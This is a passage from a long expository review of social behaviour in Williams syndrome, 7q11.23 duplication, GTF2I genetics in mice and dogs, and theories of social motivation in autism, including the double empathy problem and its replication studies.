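The evidence on attention counts against the idea that faces in general hold the attention of people with Williams syndrome unusually strongly. *I see happy people* mainly found that happy faces attracted their attention more than usual, but angry ones did not. If all faces held their attention, the expression should have made little difference. They don't overlook threatening expressions altogether, though. In *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces*, a frightened face still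 stood out to them among neutral ones, as it does for S.M. People with Williams syndrome might also look at faces for a long time because they enjoy them, so long looking is weak evidence for a separate problem with attention.

Weak inhibition is harder to assess. Capitão and colleagues used a go/no-go task, in which participants press a key for most items but hold back for a few. In one version they pressed for the letter A but not for X, and in others they pressed for neutral faces but not for happy, angry or frightened ones. Participants with Williams syndrome wrongly pressed no more often than the others, even for happy faces, which should have been the most tempting. But each version had only ten items that required holding back, so the task could have missed a moderate weakness. An earlier study by Melanie Porter and others found poor performance on a similar task but did not directly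 compare it with that of typical people.

Sitting at a computer is also very different from seeing a friendly stranger across a car park. Researchers have found that people with Williams syndrome have other difficulties with self-control and planning, and *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* cites a finding that two thirds of children with the syndrome meet the criteria for ADHD. Weak inhibition probably makes them more likely to approach strangers. But most children with ADHD do not treat every stranger as a friend, so weak inhibition is unlikely to be the main cause.

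### Fear, reward or both

The best direct evidence for high social reward comes from a study of learning. In *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, people with the syndrome learned better when the feedback on their choices was social, while typical people and people with other intellectual disabilities did not. This is better evidence of reward than a brain response to a smile, because a reward makes people repeat whatever led to it. Social feedback might have helped only by keeping the participants' attention, but that would not easily explain why it didn't help people with other intellectual disabilities.

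Low fear alone wouldn't fully explain why people with Williams syndrome approach strangers, because losing a fear of strangers removes a reason to avoid them without giving a reason to approach them. People with Williams syndrome are also unusually interested in people they already know, which suggests that they find company more appealing than most people do. They also keep seeking company even though others often reject them.

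High social reward doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, because it doesn't account for why angry faces produce so little arousal or why the amygdala responds so weakly to frightened ones. The evidence favours a combination, in which positive signals from other people attract people with Williams syndrome more than usual and threatening signals deter them less. Reduced reactions to threat have been measured more often, but greater social reward explains more of the behaviour.

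It is less clear whether the deletion causes both changes directly or whether one leads to the other. A baby who found smiles especially pleasant might have so many happy encounters with strangers that wariness never developed. Or a baby with little wariness might have more chances to learn that strangers are fun. Because Williams syndrome can be diagnosed early, researchers could follow infants and measure their enjoyment of people and wariness of strangers separately to see which becomes unusual first.

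### Sharing and fairness

Foti and colleagues tested whether people who are very fond of others also treat them generously. Their study in Rome compared 17 people with Williams syndrome, aged 8 to 41, with 20 typical children of about six, who had a similar mental age. Each participant received six sweets and could put any number of them in a box for another child, who was not there. The experimenter turned away while they decided.

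The two groups gave similar amounts at first. Before two further rounds, an adult sat beside the participant and gave away either five of her six sweets or only one. After watching her, the participants with Williams syndrome gave more than they had at first, and the typical children gave less. After the generous example, 29% of the participants with Williams syndrome gave away more than half of their sweets, compared with 12% at first. Among the typical children, 10% did so after the generous example and none did at first.

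Oddly, those with the syndrome also gave more after watching the adult keep five sweets for herself. Whether the adult was generous or selfish made no reliable difference in either group. Foti and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome saw any gift as a kind act and wanted to do something kind themselves.

The participants may have changed their giving because they were playing again, not because they had watched the adult, since the round without an example always came first. Perhaps the typical children grew more attached to their sweets and the others grew more relaxed. Such a change would look the same after either example, as it did. A group that played three times without watching anyone would help show whether repetition was the cause.

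The second experiment tested fairness, with 14 people with Williams syndrome and 17 typical children. Each participant sat opposite a puppet, and an experimenter put sweets in front of both. The participant could pull a green handle to accept the split, or a red one to reject it, in which case neither got anything. Foti and colleagues expected those with Williams syndrome to accept one sweet for themselves and four for the puppet, since this would be generous and they would lose nothing by it. But like the typical children, they rejected this split more often than an equal one, giving up their only sweet to stop the puppet getting four.

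Neither group was more likely to reject a four-to-one split in their own favour than an equal split. Typical children in several countries start to refuse such splits at about eight to ten years old, so people with a mental age of six may not yet understand why they should, however fond they are of others. Low mental age can't explain the first result as easily, because someone who just wanted to be nice would have found it simpler to accept the split.

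Liking people therefore seems to be at least partly separate from wanting a fair share. Being very fond of others did not stop the participants with Williams syndrome from minding when they got less, or make them willing to give up an unfair advantage. However, the groups were too small to show that people with Williams syndrome care exactly as much about fairness as typical children do, and participants might have been more generous to a real child than to a puppet.

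Ordinary sharing may not be a good measure of fondness. Foti and colleagues note that autistic children, who tend to have lower social motivation, also share as much as typical children of similar IQ. Children may learn how much people usually give.

### Wanting contact and managing it

People can enjoy company without being socially skilled. Many people with Williams syndrome resemble a group of autistic people whom Lorna Wing and Judith Gould called "active but odd". They eagerly seek others out, but may stand too close or deliver a monologue about a favourite subject.

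Estimates of how many people with Williams syndrome also qualify as autistic depend on the method. In the largest study that *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* cites, 30% to 35% of 100 children reached the cut-off for the autism spectrum on a standard observation test. In the paper's own study, which also used an interview with parents, researchers diagnosed only three of 24 participants as autistic. Someone can reach the cut-off through awkward conversation alone, so the higher figure probably includes people whom a clinician would not diagnose.

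People with Williams syndrome have particular difficulty with conversation. Katsarou and Kyvrakidou (2026), in *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, reviewed nine studies and found consistent problems with pragmatic language, the use of language in social situations. People with the syndrome often speak fluently and may have a large vocabulary, but they have trouble staying on a topic, letting a conversation go back and forth, and adapting what they say to the listener. Fluent speech can hide these problems from someone who has just met them, which may be one reason they make a good first impression and then struggle to keep friends.

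Intellectual disability accounts for some of this, but probably not all. An earlier comparison found more social difficulties in children with Williams syndrome than in non-autistic children with other developmental conditions.

Deborah Riby and colleagues provide more direct evidence that wanting social contact is separate from being good at it. They divided people with Williams syndrome, aged 6 to 36, into two groups by their level of general anxiety. The more anxious group had more trouble noticing social cues, understanding them and communicating, but the two groups did not differ in social motivation.

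## Genes that change sociability: deletion and duplication of the Williams syndrome region

People with Williams syndrome have one copy of a stretch of chromosome 7 where most people have two. Some people have three, and many of them are extremely shy. Comparing the two groups is a rare chance to see how the number of copies of these genes affects human sociability.

### One copy or three

The Williams syndrome region, at 7q11.23 on chromosome 7, contains 25 to 28 genes, depending on where the chromosome breaks and how researchers count. Nearly identical DNA sequences flank the region on both sides. When an egg or sperm forms, paired chromosomes line up and exchange pieces, and these flanking sequences sometimes line up with the wrong copy. The exchange then removes the region from one chromosome and adds a second copy to the other. A child who inherits the shortened chromosome has Williams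 syndrome, and a child who inherits the lengthened one has 7q11.23 duplication syndrome.

The duplication is probably about as common as the deletion. GeneReviews' *7q11.23 Duplication Syndrome*, a reference entry for clinicians, estimates its prevalence at 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 20,000. But by 2021 researchers had identified only about 150 people with it, perhaps because its effects are often milder and its facial features less distinctive.

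Carolyn Mervis and colleagues reported in *Duplication of GTF2I results in separation anxiety in mice and humans* (2012) that 30% of children aged 4 to 12 with the duplication had separation anxiety disorder, an excessive fear of being parted from parents, compared with fewer than 5% of children with Williams syndrome. The Transmitter's *Cognition and behavior* gives the counts as 8 of 27 children and 9 of 214.

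*Children with 7q11.23 duplication syndrome* (2015), by Mervis's team, reported a lower rate in a larger sample. The team assessed 63 children aged 4 to 17, and 12.9% had separation anxiety disorder. That is about eight children, as in the smaller sample, so if the larger sample included the smaller one, hardly any of the added children had the disorder. Social anxiety was much more common. Half of the children had social phobia, and 29% had selective mutism, in which a child consistently fails to speak in some situations despite being able to speak.

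The table compares these children with people who have Williams syndrome. The Williams figures for specific phobias and generalised anxiety come from 119 children and adolescents described in *Addressing fears of children with Williams syndrome*.

| | Williams syndrome (one copy) | Duplication (three copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Social phobia | Uncommon | 50% |
| Separation anxiety disorder | Under 5% | 30%, then 13% |
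| Specific phobia | 54% | 53% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 12% | About 15% |
| Speech | Often fluent | Delayed, with a speech disorder in 83% |
| Average IQ | 50–60 | 85 |

### Why the comparison is useful

Williams syndrome alone can't show that the number of copies of these genes affects sociability. Losing one copy of the region might make children outgoing just because it disturbs brain development, and many other disturbances might have the same effect. An extra copy also disturbs development, so if disturbance were all that mattered, children with the deletion and children with the duplication should differ from other children in the same direction.

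That seems to be true of specific phobias, which are almost equally common in the two groups. But social anxiety is common in people with three copies and uncommon in those with one, which suggests that the amount of something these genes produce affects social anxiety in particular. Children in both groups have developmental delays, and many have heart disease, so neither problem can easily explain why one group is forward and the other shy.

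Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025), in *WBSCR Locus*, report that people with a triplication, who have four copies of the region, resemble those with the duplication but have more severe symptoms. This also fits the pattern, though very few such people are known.

The argument has several weak points:

- Separation anxiety doesn't rise steadily with the number of copies. It is about as rare with one copy as in the general population, who have two, and increases only with three. It may already be so rare with two copies that losing one can't reduce it much.
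- Speech problems could cause some of the shyness. A child whom strangers can't understand has good reason to dread talking to them.
- Not every team has found high rates of social phobia. Dentici and colleagues (2020), in *7q11.23 Microduplication Syndrome*, diagnosed anxiety disorders in more than 75% of their patients with the duplication but social phobia in none. Several were socially inhibited without meeting the full criteria, and some were disinhibited.
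- The two groups are not opposites in every social respect. Autism is more common than usual in both, and clinicians diagnosed it in 19% of children with the duplication after a full assessment.

Even the autism figure depends on distinguishing autism from shyness. The Transmitter reports that clinicians ruled out autism in 16 children with the duplication who had reached the autism cut-off in a standard interview. Bonita Klein-Tasman, one of the researchers, points out that shyness alone may keep a child from asking an examiner for more blocks.

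Gene dose therefore probably affects social anxiety, but the evidence for a smooth scale from shy to outgoing is much weaker. A better test would use the same measure of how readily people with one, two and three copies of the region approach strangers, and account for differences in their speech.

### Searching for the responsible genes

Researchers can narrow the list of genes by studying the few people missing only part of the stretch. This worked well for heart disease. People with a mutation in one of the genes, *ELN*, have the narrowed arteries typical of Williams syndrome but not the facial features. *ELN* carries the instructions for elastin, which makes arteries stretchy.

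*GTF2I*, near one end of the region, is the main gene suspected of affecting sociability. Its protein is a transcription factor, which adjusts how active other genes are. A neighbouring gene, *GTF2IRD1*, produces a similar protein, and most deletions remove both genes. Barak and Feng describe rare exceptions. One person whose deletion left *GTF2I* intact was less social than people with the full deletion. Another, with reduced *GTF2IRD1* activity but normal *GTF2I* activity, had normal social behaviour and delayed language.

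These cases suggest that *GTF2I* affects sociability, but they are few and have another possible explanation. The geneticist Lucy Osborne told The Transmitter that people whose deletion spares *GTF2I* have IQs about 20 points higher on average. They might approach strangers less because they have learned more about whom to trust.

### Mice with missing genes

Mice have a matching stretch on chromosome 5, which researchers can delete piece by piece. In *Induced chromosome deletions cause hypersociability and other features of Williams–Beuren syndrome*, Li and colleagues (2009) removed one copy of each half separately. They linked increased sociability to the half containing *Gtf2i* (the mouse version of the gene) and cognitive problems to the other half. But according to *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, both kinds of mice showed heightened interest in other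 mice in one of the tests, so the division was not complete.

For *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i, associated with Williams syndrome* (2019), Boaz Barak, Guoping Feng and colleagues then deleted both copies of *Gtf2i* in mice, but only in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain, which make other neurons more likely to fire. When two unfamiliar mice met, pairs with the deletion spent longer in close contact than normal pairs did. With eight pairs of each kind, the reported significance level (p = 0.03) implies a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. That is large, though such small samples often exaggerate effects. The mice with the deletion also preferred an unfamiliar mouse to an object more strongly than normal mice did, and they were more anxious in open spaces.

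Of the genes with significantly reduced activity in the mice's cortex, 70% were involved in myelin, the fatty insulation that helps nerve fibres carry signals quickly. The team had expected to find the cause inside the neurons, but myelin is made by other cells, called oligodendrocytes, which still had working *Gtf2i*. The mice had fewer mature oligodendrocytes and thinner myelin, evidently because the altered neurons failed to support these cells. Brain tissue from three people with Williams syndrome showed similar changes.

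To find out whether poor insulation affected social behaviour, the researchers tried two drugs:

1. Clemastine encourages oligodendrocytes to mature. After two weeks of it, the mice had thicker myelin, and their preference for a strange mouse over an object fell to a normal level. The difference between 11 treated and 10 untreated mutant mice was about one standard deviation (p = 0.03).
2. 4-aminopyridine improves the conduction of signals without repairing the myelin. A single dose also brought the social preference down to normal.

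The drug in the second result acted within hours, which is too fast to have rewired the brain. At least some of the extra sociability therefore seems to depend on how signals travel at the time, rather than on permanent differences in wiring. However, the clemastine comparison did not include normal mice given the drug, so clemastine might make any mouse less sociable. Improving one kind of social preference in a mouse also doesn't show that either drug would change how a person with Williams syndrome feels about strangers.

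People with Williams syndrome are missing only one copy of *GTF2I*, but they are missing it in every cell. Mice with the same loss also had thinner myelin and a stronger social preference, which makes the mouse results more relevant to people.

Experiments with extra copies have been less consistent. In the 2012 study, mouse pups with extra copies of *Gtf2i* made more ultrasonic calls when separated from their mothers than pups with one or two copies. This resembles the pattern in children, but pups also call for reasons other than missing their mothers. The thesis *Effect of Gtf2i Gene in Anxiety* found that even an injection of salt water changed the calls, and that the effect depended on the number of copies, so sensitivity to pain may be involved.

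Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017), in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, used a range of tests, including some that measured how hard a mouse would work to reach another mouse. Mice missing one copy of *Gtf2i* were more social than normal, but mice with an extra copy were not less social than normal. The mouse evidence that losing a copy increases sociability is therefore stronger than the evidence that gaining one reduces it.

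The neighbouring gene, *Gtf2ird1*, seems less important for social behaviour. Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues (2023), in *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, restored it in mice with a Williams-like deletion. The mice improved on some tests of movement and sensation, but their social behaviour did not change.

### What a sociable mouse is doing

Most of these experiments measure how long a mouse spends near a stranger. A mouse could stay because it enjoys company, is curious, or has forgotten that it has already met the other mouse. Osborne raised the possibility that forgetting explains why mice with one copy of *Gtf2i* keep investigating a mouse that should have become familiar. That explanation is not very convincing, because *Role of Splice Variants of Gtf2i* reports that these mice have normal learning and memory. The Transmitter also reports that they show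 little interest in new objects.

Even if the mice do want more company, that desire may work differently in people. Barak and Feng point out that mice and people rely on different sensory cues and seek contact for different reasons, so social behaviour is harder to compare across species than the workings of cells. A mouse judges a stranger largely by smell, and it can't be told, as a toddler can, that strangers might be dangerous. Experiments on mice can show that a gene affects social behaviour and how it alters cells, but not whether people with Williams syndrome have less social fear or find company more rewarding.

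### Dogs and wolves

Dogs, like people, seek out human company. In 2017, Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues looked for genetic differences that might explain why dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are. An earlier scan of dog and wolf genomes had found signs of selection near the part of dog chromosome 6 that matches the Williams syndrome region. Shepelev and colleagues report that the closer search found 89 structural variants, in this case pieces of DNA that had copied themselves into new places. Four were associated with how attentive an animal was to people, including one in *GTF2I* and one in *GTF2IRD1*.

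The behavioural tests involved fewer than 30 animals. Dogs and wolves also differ at many other places in the genome, so a variant that is common in dogs could be associated with friendliness without causing it. The other two variants were in *WBSCR17*, a gene just outside the stretch that people with Williams syndrome usually lose, so the dog and human evidence implicates the same part of the genome but not entirely the same genes.

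Later work found that chemical marks on the inserted DNA were associated with changed activity in several genes in the region, including *GTF2I* and *WBSCR17*, and that a single insertion could affect more than one gene. This makes it more plausible that the variants have an effect and helps to explain how they might act, but their link to friendliness still needs to be tested in a much larger number of dogs.

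### Approaching others and responding to their distress

People with Williams syndrome often seem unusually empathic as well as sociable. If the same genes directly caused both traits, mice missing those genes should react more strongly to another mouse's distress. Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models*, using mice missing one copy of either half of the Williams syndrome region.

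In one experiment, a mouse watched another receive repeated electric shocks to its feet. Mice often freeze when they see this, without being shocked themselves, and may freeze again when they return to the same place a day later. In another experiment, a mouse met a companion that had just been shocked, and the researchers measured how much it groomed and touched the companion. Mice with either half-deletion behaved much like their normal littermates in both experiments. Mice lacking both copies of any one of four other genes in the region also froze about as much as normal mice.

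The most informative mice were those missing the half of the region that contains *Gtf2i*, since earlier experiments had found them more sociable. If they approach other mice more but react normally to the distress of others, the two tendencies must have at least partly different causes. So and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome may seem more empathic because they are less inhibited around others. This fits the suspicion that a child with the syndrome might comfort an adult mainly to be close to them.

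The experiment was too small to show this convincingly. The freezing test compared 12 of these mice with 9 normal ones, so the team had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. They could have missed an effect on empathy as large as the effect on sociability in Barak's mice. They also did not test mice with the full deletion, and some effects may appear only when all the genes are missing.

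Freezing is a crude measure of empathy, too. A mouse might freeze because another mouse's squeaks warn it of danger, without feeling any concern for that mouse. The results are therefore some evidence that the deletion doesn't make distress more contagious, but weaker evidence that it leaves compassion unchanged.

### Why no gene codes for friendliness

Changing the gene *GTF2I* seems to make mice more sociable, and probably does the same in people. Newspapers sometimes call a gene like this a "friendliness gene", but it carries the instructions for a protein that helps to regulate many other genes in cells throughout the body, not one specific to social behaviour. In mice, the protein is most abundant before and soon after birth. Mouse embryos with no *Gtf2i* die, mainly because the tube that should become the brain and spinal cord fails to close.

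Deleting *Gtf2i* from neurons also alters the cells that insulate them, and *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i results in developmental microglial alterations* (2024) reports changes in the brain's immune cells. Other genes in the region matter too. Bosman, el Azzouzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome*, found twisted blood vessels in the brains of mice with an unusually long deletion, and suggest that poor circulation contributes to their behaviour. According to Barak and Feng, *GTF2I* accounted for only 10% to 20% of the disturbed gene activity in the relevant pathways in stem cells from people with the deletion or duplication.

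Over years of meeting people, a child also learns from how they respond. Strangers may respond warmly to a baby who smiles at everyone and impatiently to a child who can't get words out. The same stretch of DNA can therefore lead to quite different people. GeneReviews warns that doctors can't predict how the duplication will affect a child, even when they know how it has affected the child's parent.

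## Wanting company: social motivation in autism

Many people with Williams syndrome want a great deal of company but have trouble socialising. According to a well-known theory, autistic people have trouble socialising because they have wanted company less since infancy. Psychologists use the term "social motivation" for how strongly a person seeks, enjoys and works to keep contact with others. If the theory is right, autism shows what happens when an innate drive for company is weak. But many autistic people say they do want company, and some researchers think the theory's supporters mistake unusual behaviour for a lack of interest.

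### The theory

For decades, one of the leading explanations of autism was a difficulty in working out what other people think. Geraldine Dawson and other psychologists suspected that an earlier problem with motivation lay behind this. Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*, gave the idea its best-known form. It amounts to a chain of causes:

1. An infant finds contact with people less rewarding than other infants do.
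2. The infant therefore pays less attention to people.
3. This means less practice with faces, speech and the give and take of conversation.
4. With less practice, the child develops weaker social skills, including weaker understanding of other minds.

This is bootstrapping in reverse, and the gradual decline in eye-looking among infants later diagnosed with autism would fit it.

Chevallier and colleagues divide social motivation into three parts. Social orienting is the tendency to notice people before other things. Social reward is the pleasure or reinforcement that contact brings, and it includes both wanting contact enough to work for it and liking it when it comes. For example, toddlers strongly prefer getting a prize with a partner to getting it alone. Social maintaining is the work people do to keep relationships going, such as flattering a friend or hiding disappointment at a present.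 People often do this without noticing, as when they copy the mannerisms of someone they are talking to.

The theory concerns only one social motive, the wish for friendly, cooperative contact. Chevallier and colleagues suggest that it evolved because people depended on partners. Aché hunters catch nothing on about 40% of their hunts, and Hadza hunters on more than 90%, so anyone others did not want to share with would have gone hungry. Sexual desire and the bond between parent and child are older and serve different needs. Chevallier and colleagues argue that autism leaves both intact. Autistic children respond much as other children do when a parent leaves and comes back, and autistic adults generally want romantic partners, even if they find courtship difficult.

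### Attention, pleasure and flattery

The evidence on orienting is the most extensive. *Reward processing differences in autism* reports that autistic toddlers as young as 12 months turn less towards faces or the sound of their own name than toddlers with other developmental delays. This comparison makes generally slow development a less likely explanation. When shown a photograph of friends chatting, older autistic children look more at the background and less at the friends.

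Attention is a poor measure of motivation, though. *Social attention in anorexia nervosa and autism spectrum disorder* found that autistic participants looked at faces less than comparison participants did, but those with greater difficulties in social motivation looked at them no less than the others. If weak motivation were the cause, they should have looked less.

A more direct method is to ask people what they enjoy. Chevallier, Grèzes and colleagues (2012), in *Brief Report*, gave 29 autistic adolescents and a matched group a questionnaire about pleasure in social and non-social situations. The autistic adolescents reported less pleasure than the matched group only in social situations, and those with more severe autism reported the least. This is good evidence that many autistic teenagers enjoy company less, but it can't show why. Years of being teased or misunderstood might well have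 reduced their enjoyment.

*Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism* reports that autistic participants learned less well from social rewards than from money. Like the learning experiment in Williams syndrome, this is more direct evidence about reward than a measurement of gaze or a questionnaire, which relies on what people say about themselves.

One experiment on maintaining relationships tested whether children would flatter someone who had drawn a bad picture. Children rated the picture, then rated it again after learning that the experimenter had drawn it. Most children become more generous when the artist is present, but autistic children's ratings changed little. Those who reported less pleasure in company also flattered less. Similarly, autistic adults gave no more to charity when someone was watching. But a child who cares about the artist's feelings may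 still not flatter, perhaps because they don't realise the artist would mind or because they think they should answer honestly.

### Is the difference specific to social reward?

*Functional Connectivity During Social Reward Processing in Autistic and Neurotypical Adolescents* explains that money and social rewards activate many of the same brain regions, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. A fault in these shared regions should therefore weaken responses to both kinds of reward, whereas a weak drive for company should weaken responses to smiles or praise but not to money.

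In 2018, Caitlin Clements and colleagues pooled the brain-scanning studies in a meta-analysis and found unusual responses to both social and non-social rewards. *Selective Mutism and Its Relations to Social Anxiety Disorder and Autism Spectrum* notes that the difference was no greater for social rewards than for non-social ones, which is a serious problem for the original theory. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* concludes that the theory should be widened to cover reward in general, so that an infant with early signs of autism would be less motivated to engage with people and with everything else.

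The wider version, a general shortage of reward, fits the scans better but is hard to reconcile with how autistic people behave. Many have intense interests in trains, dinosaurs, numbers or some other subject, and will pursue them for hours. *Social Orienting and Attention Is Influenced by the Presence of Competing Nonsocial* points out that such interests suggest increased activity in the reward system.

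The scans may also have been a weak test, because participants typically see a photograph of a smiling stranger, which is much less rewarding than spending time with a friend. Chevallier and colleagues had already suggested in 2012 that early results might be inconsistent because the studies lacked strong social rewards.

Tasks that require effort are another way to measure social motivation, because people work harder for what they want more. *From early markers to neuro-developmental mechanisms of autism* cites one in which autistic children worked as hard to see faces on a computer as typically developing children did. This counts against the idea that autistic children want company less, although seeing a picture of a face, like seeing a smile in a scanner, is not the same as having company.

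Attempts to make social contact more rewarding have not supported the theory either. Oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour, seemed promising, but *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* reports that several studies found no effect or a harmful one. The theory could still be right, since oxytocin may not increase social reward.

### Jaswal and Akhtar's criticism

In Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, the psychologists Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar attack an assumption behind much of this research, that someone who behaves in an unusual way towards people must not be interested in them. They offer other explanations for four behaviours that researchers have read as a lack of interest:

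- Low eye contact. People often look away in order to think or remember, and many autistic people say that eye contact is stressful or makes it harder to listen.
- Infrequent pointing. A child has to plan and time a movement in order to point, and many autistic children have difficulty with movement.
- Repetitive movements such as hand-flapping. These can calm a person down or help with too much noise and light, and some may be involuntary.
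- Echolalia, the repetition of other people's words. A child who answers "Do you want juice?" with "Do you want juice?" may be asking for juice, or may be keeping up a conversation with the only words available.

Their main evidence is testimony from autistic people, who have repeatedly written and said that they want friends and feel the lack of them. *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes* supports this, reporting that most autistic adolescents and adults in earlier studies expressed much the same desire for friendships as their non-autistic peers. Autistic children also tend to say they are lonely, and many develop depression.

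Chevallier and colleagues read the evidence on loneliness differently. About half of autistic adults say they have no particular friends, yet some studies found that autistic people were no lonelier than others, or that their loneliness had little to do with how much contact they had. These findings could mean that autistic people are content with little company, but they could equally mean that the contact they have isn't satisfying, since a child can spend every break in a group that ignores them.

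Jaswal and Akhtar also think the assumption does harm. Social motivation depends partly on how other people respond. If a teacher decides that a boy who never looks up isn't interested in people, she will probably talk to him less, and he will have fewer chances to show that he is interested. An outsider who then counted his conversations would find the low social involvement that the theory predicts.

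### What defenders can reply

The alternative explanations apply well to eye contact and echolalia, but they don't account for some of the evidence. The idea that autistic people look away to concentrate, for example, does not explain why autistic adolescents said they enjoyed social situations less. Taking autistic testimony seriously means counting their answers as well as those of autistic people who say they want more company.

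Memoirs and interviews come from autistic people who are good at using language, and those who speak little may differ from them. We therefore can't assume either that someone who speaks little shares a memoirist's wish for friends or that they lack it.

Defenders can also distinguish wanting friends from enjoying people's company. A woman might want a best friend, and suffer from not having one, but still find most conversations dull. Chevallier and colleagues allowed for this by separating wanting from liking, and they acknowledged that researchers had not yet established whether autism affects both. They also think attachment and romantic interest are intact in autism, so an autistic man's longing for a partner does not contradict their theory.

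If loneliness, a wish for friends and a longing for love don't count as evidence against the theory, as this reply implies, it is hard to say what would. The theory is easiest to test, and to challenge, where it makes a claim about ordinary friendship.

Autistic people vary in how much they want company. Chevallier and colleagues themselves asked whether the theory applies to the "active but odd" group, who eagerly seek others out. Some autistic people may well have a weak drive for company, but Jaswal and Akhtar's evidence shows that others don't, probably including most of those who can tell researchers what they want.

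### The double empathy problem

In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences and expectations differ, but that people blame the autistic person. He called this the double empathy problem. "Empathy" here mainly means understanding. Whether autistic people are less moved by others' distress is a separate question.

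There is plenty of evidence that the misunderstanding is mutual. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which non-autistic people had trouble reading autistic people's facial expressions and states of mind, and thought them more self-centred than they were. Non-autistic people also form negative impressions of autistic people very quickly, and are then less willing to talk to them. Autistic people often say they feel more relaxed with one another, and some prefer a blunt way of talking that others find rude.

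This offers another cause of low social reward. Someone with an ordinary drive for company still gets less out of it than other people do if their attempts at conversation usually confuse the listener. Over the years, that person might stop trying.

Catherine Crompton and others tested part of Milton's idea in 2020 by having people pass a story down a chain, each retelling it to the next, and counting how many details remained. They compared chains of autistic people, chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains in which the two alternated. If autistic people are simply poor communicators, the all-autistic chains should lose the most details, but if the trouble comes from a mismatch between the two groups, the mixed chains should lose the most.

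The mixed chains passed on about six fewer details on average than the autistic and non-autistic chains, which hardly differed from each other. People also reported better rapport when both were autistic or both were non-autistic. The result became influential, but the experiment had only 72 participants, 24 in each condition, which made three chains of each type. The analysis treated the 72 scores as independent, although nobody can pass on a detail that an earlier person has dropped. One forgetful person near the start of a mixed chain could have lowered the scores of everyone who came after.

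Crompton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They published their predictions and methods in advance, used chains of six, and accounted in their analysis for the links between people in the same chain. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. In two thirds of the chains, members knew who was autistic, as they had in the original experiment. Members of the other chains were not told.

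The mixed chains did no worse this time. With the statistical models taken together, the data for the fictional story were about 8 times more probable if the type of chain made no difference than if it did. For the factual passage, they were 125 times more probable.

The all-autistic chains did slightly worse in one result. In the model for the fictional story, their scores fell by about 12.6 points out of 30 between the first and sixth person, compared with about 9.5 in the non-autistic chains. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), the researchers had not predicted it, and they reported nothing similar for the factual passage, so it may well be due to chance.

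Rapport did not follow the predicted pattern either. Participants rated it from 0 to 500, separately for telling the story and for listening.

| | Tellers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic chains, compared with non-autistic | 33 points lower | 21 points lower |
| Mixed chains, compared with non-autistic | 36 points lower | 22 points lower |

Rapport in the autistic chains was therefore almost the same as in the mixed ones. These averages do not show that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other, as Crompton and colleagues write in their discussion. The difference in listeners' rapport between autistic and non-autistic chains also fell just short of significance. Knowing who was autistic seemed to raise rapport a little, by roughly 18 to 20 points, though the effect was clearly significant only for listeners.

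The simplest explanation is that the original difference was a chance result from only nine chains, or at least that it was much smaller than it appeared. The researchers suggest that their more varied sample may instead have hidden an effect of mismatch, since differences in age, gender or ethnicity can also make a conversation harder. Some younger autistic participants may also have been practised at hiding their autism.

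The new result doesn't refute the double empathy problem as a whole. Retelling a story is mostly one-way, and remembering every detail rarely matters to a friendship. The separate findings about snap judgements and misread expressions don't depend on the chains. The experiment also poses a problem for the social motivation theory, which predicts that a lifetime of missed practice should leave autistic adults worse at communicating. Those in the study communicated about as well as anyone else. However, they had high average IQs and had volunteered to spend a day talking to strangers, and the researchers had excluded anyone diagnosed with social anxiety disorder, so the group probably included few people with little desire for company.

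### Other explanations

Some autistic people may avoid social contact because it overwhelms them, rather than because they find it unrewarding. A crowded room involves noise, movement, touch and dozens of faces at once. Someone who finds this overwhelming may leave a party early, avoid eye contact and spend the next day alone, but still want friends. Steven Byrnes has proposed an account of autism along these lines. It fits the testimony about eye contact well, but it less easily explains why some autistic people seem content without company even in quiet surroundings.

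Other theories start with prediction. People normally interpret what they see and hear partly by what they expect, and in some theories autistic people give their expectations less weight, so the world surprises them more. Other people would then be especially hard to learn about, because they are much less predictable than a train or a light switch. *A multi-scale mathematical framework for modelling the dynamic nature of autism spectrum* treats friendship as something people learn from good experiences. This kind of learning is slower when the rewards are smaller or the experiences are less predictable, so a child could take years to make friends for either reason.

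The prediction account has the advantage of also explaining a liking for routine and repetition. Chevallier and colleagues accept that their social motivation theory does not explain repetitive behaviour or restricted interests, but they think this is a problem only if one expects a single cause to explain every feature of autism.

A third possibility is that other interests compete with people for a child's attention. The child might enjoy company as much as other children do, but enjoy something else more, such as train timetables.

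These explanations have different implications for what a person wants and what would help:

| Explanation | Wish for company | What should increase contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weak social reward | Low from infancy | Making contact more rewarding |
| Overload | Often ordinary | Quiet, with one person at a time |
| Poor prediction | Often ordinary | Familiar people and fixed routines |
| Competing interests | Ordinary, but outweighed | Company that shares the interest |
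| Mutual misunderstanding | Ordinary, perhaps discouraged later | People who communicate in a similar way |

Several of these could be true of the same person, or of different people with the same diagnosis. *The Autism Palette* treats autism as a set of impairments that combine differently in different people, and weak social motivation may be one of them. This is the most plausible view, given how much autistic people vary. It would also explain why studies keep finding real but modest average differences, and why results so often differ from one sample to the next. Its weakness is that almost any result can be made to fit it, unless researchers can say in advance which people belong to which group.

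### Autism as evidence for a separate drive

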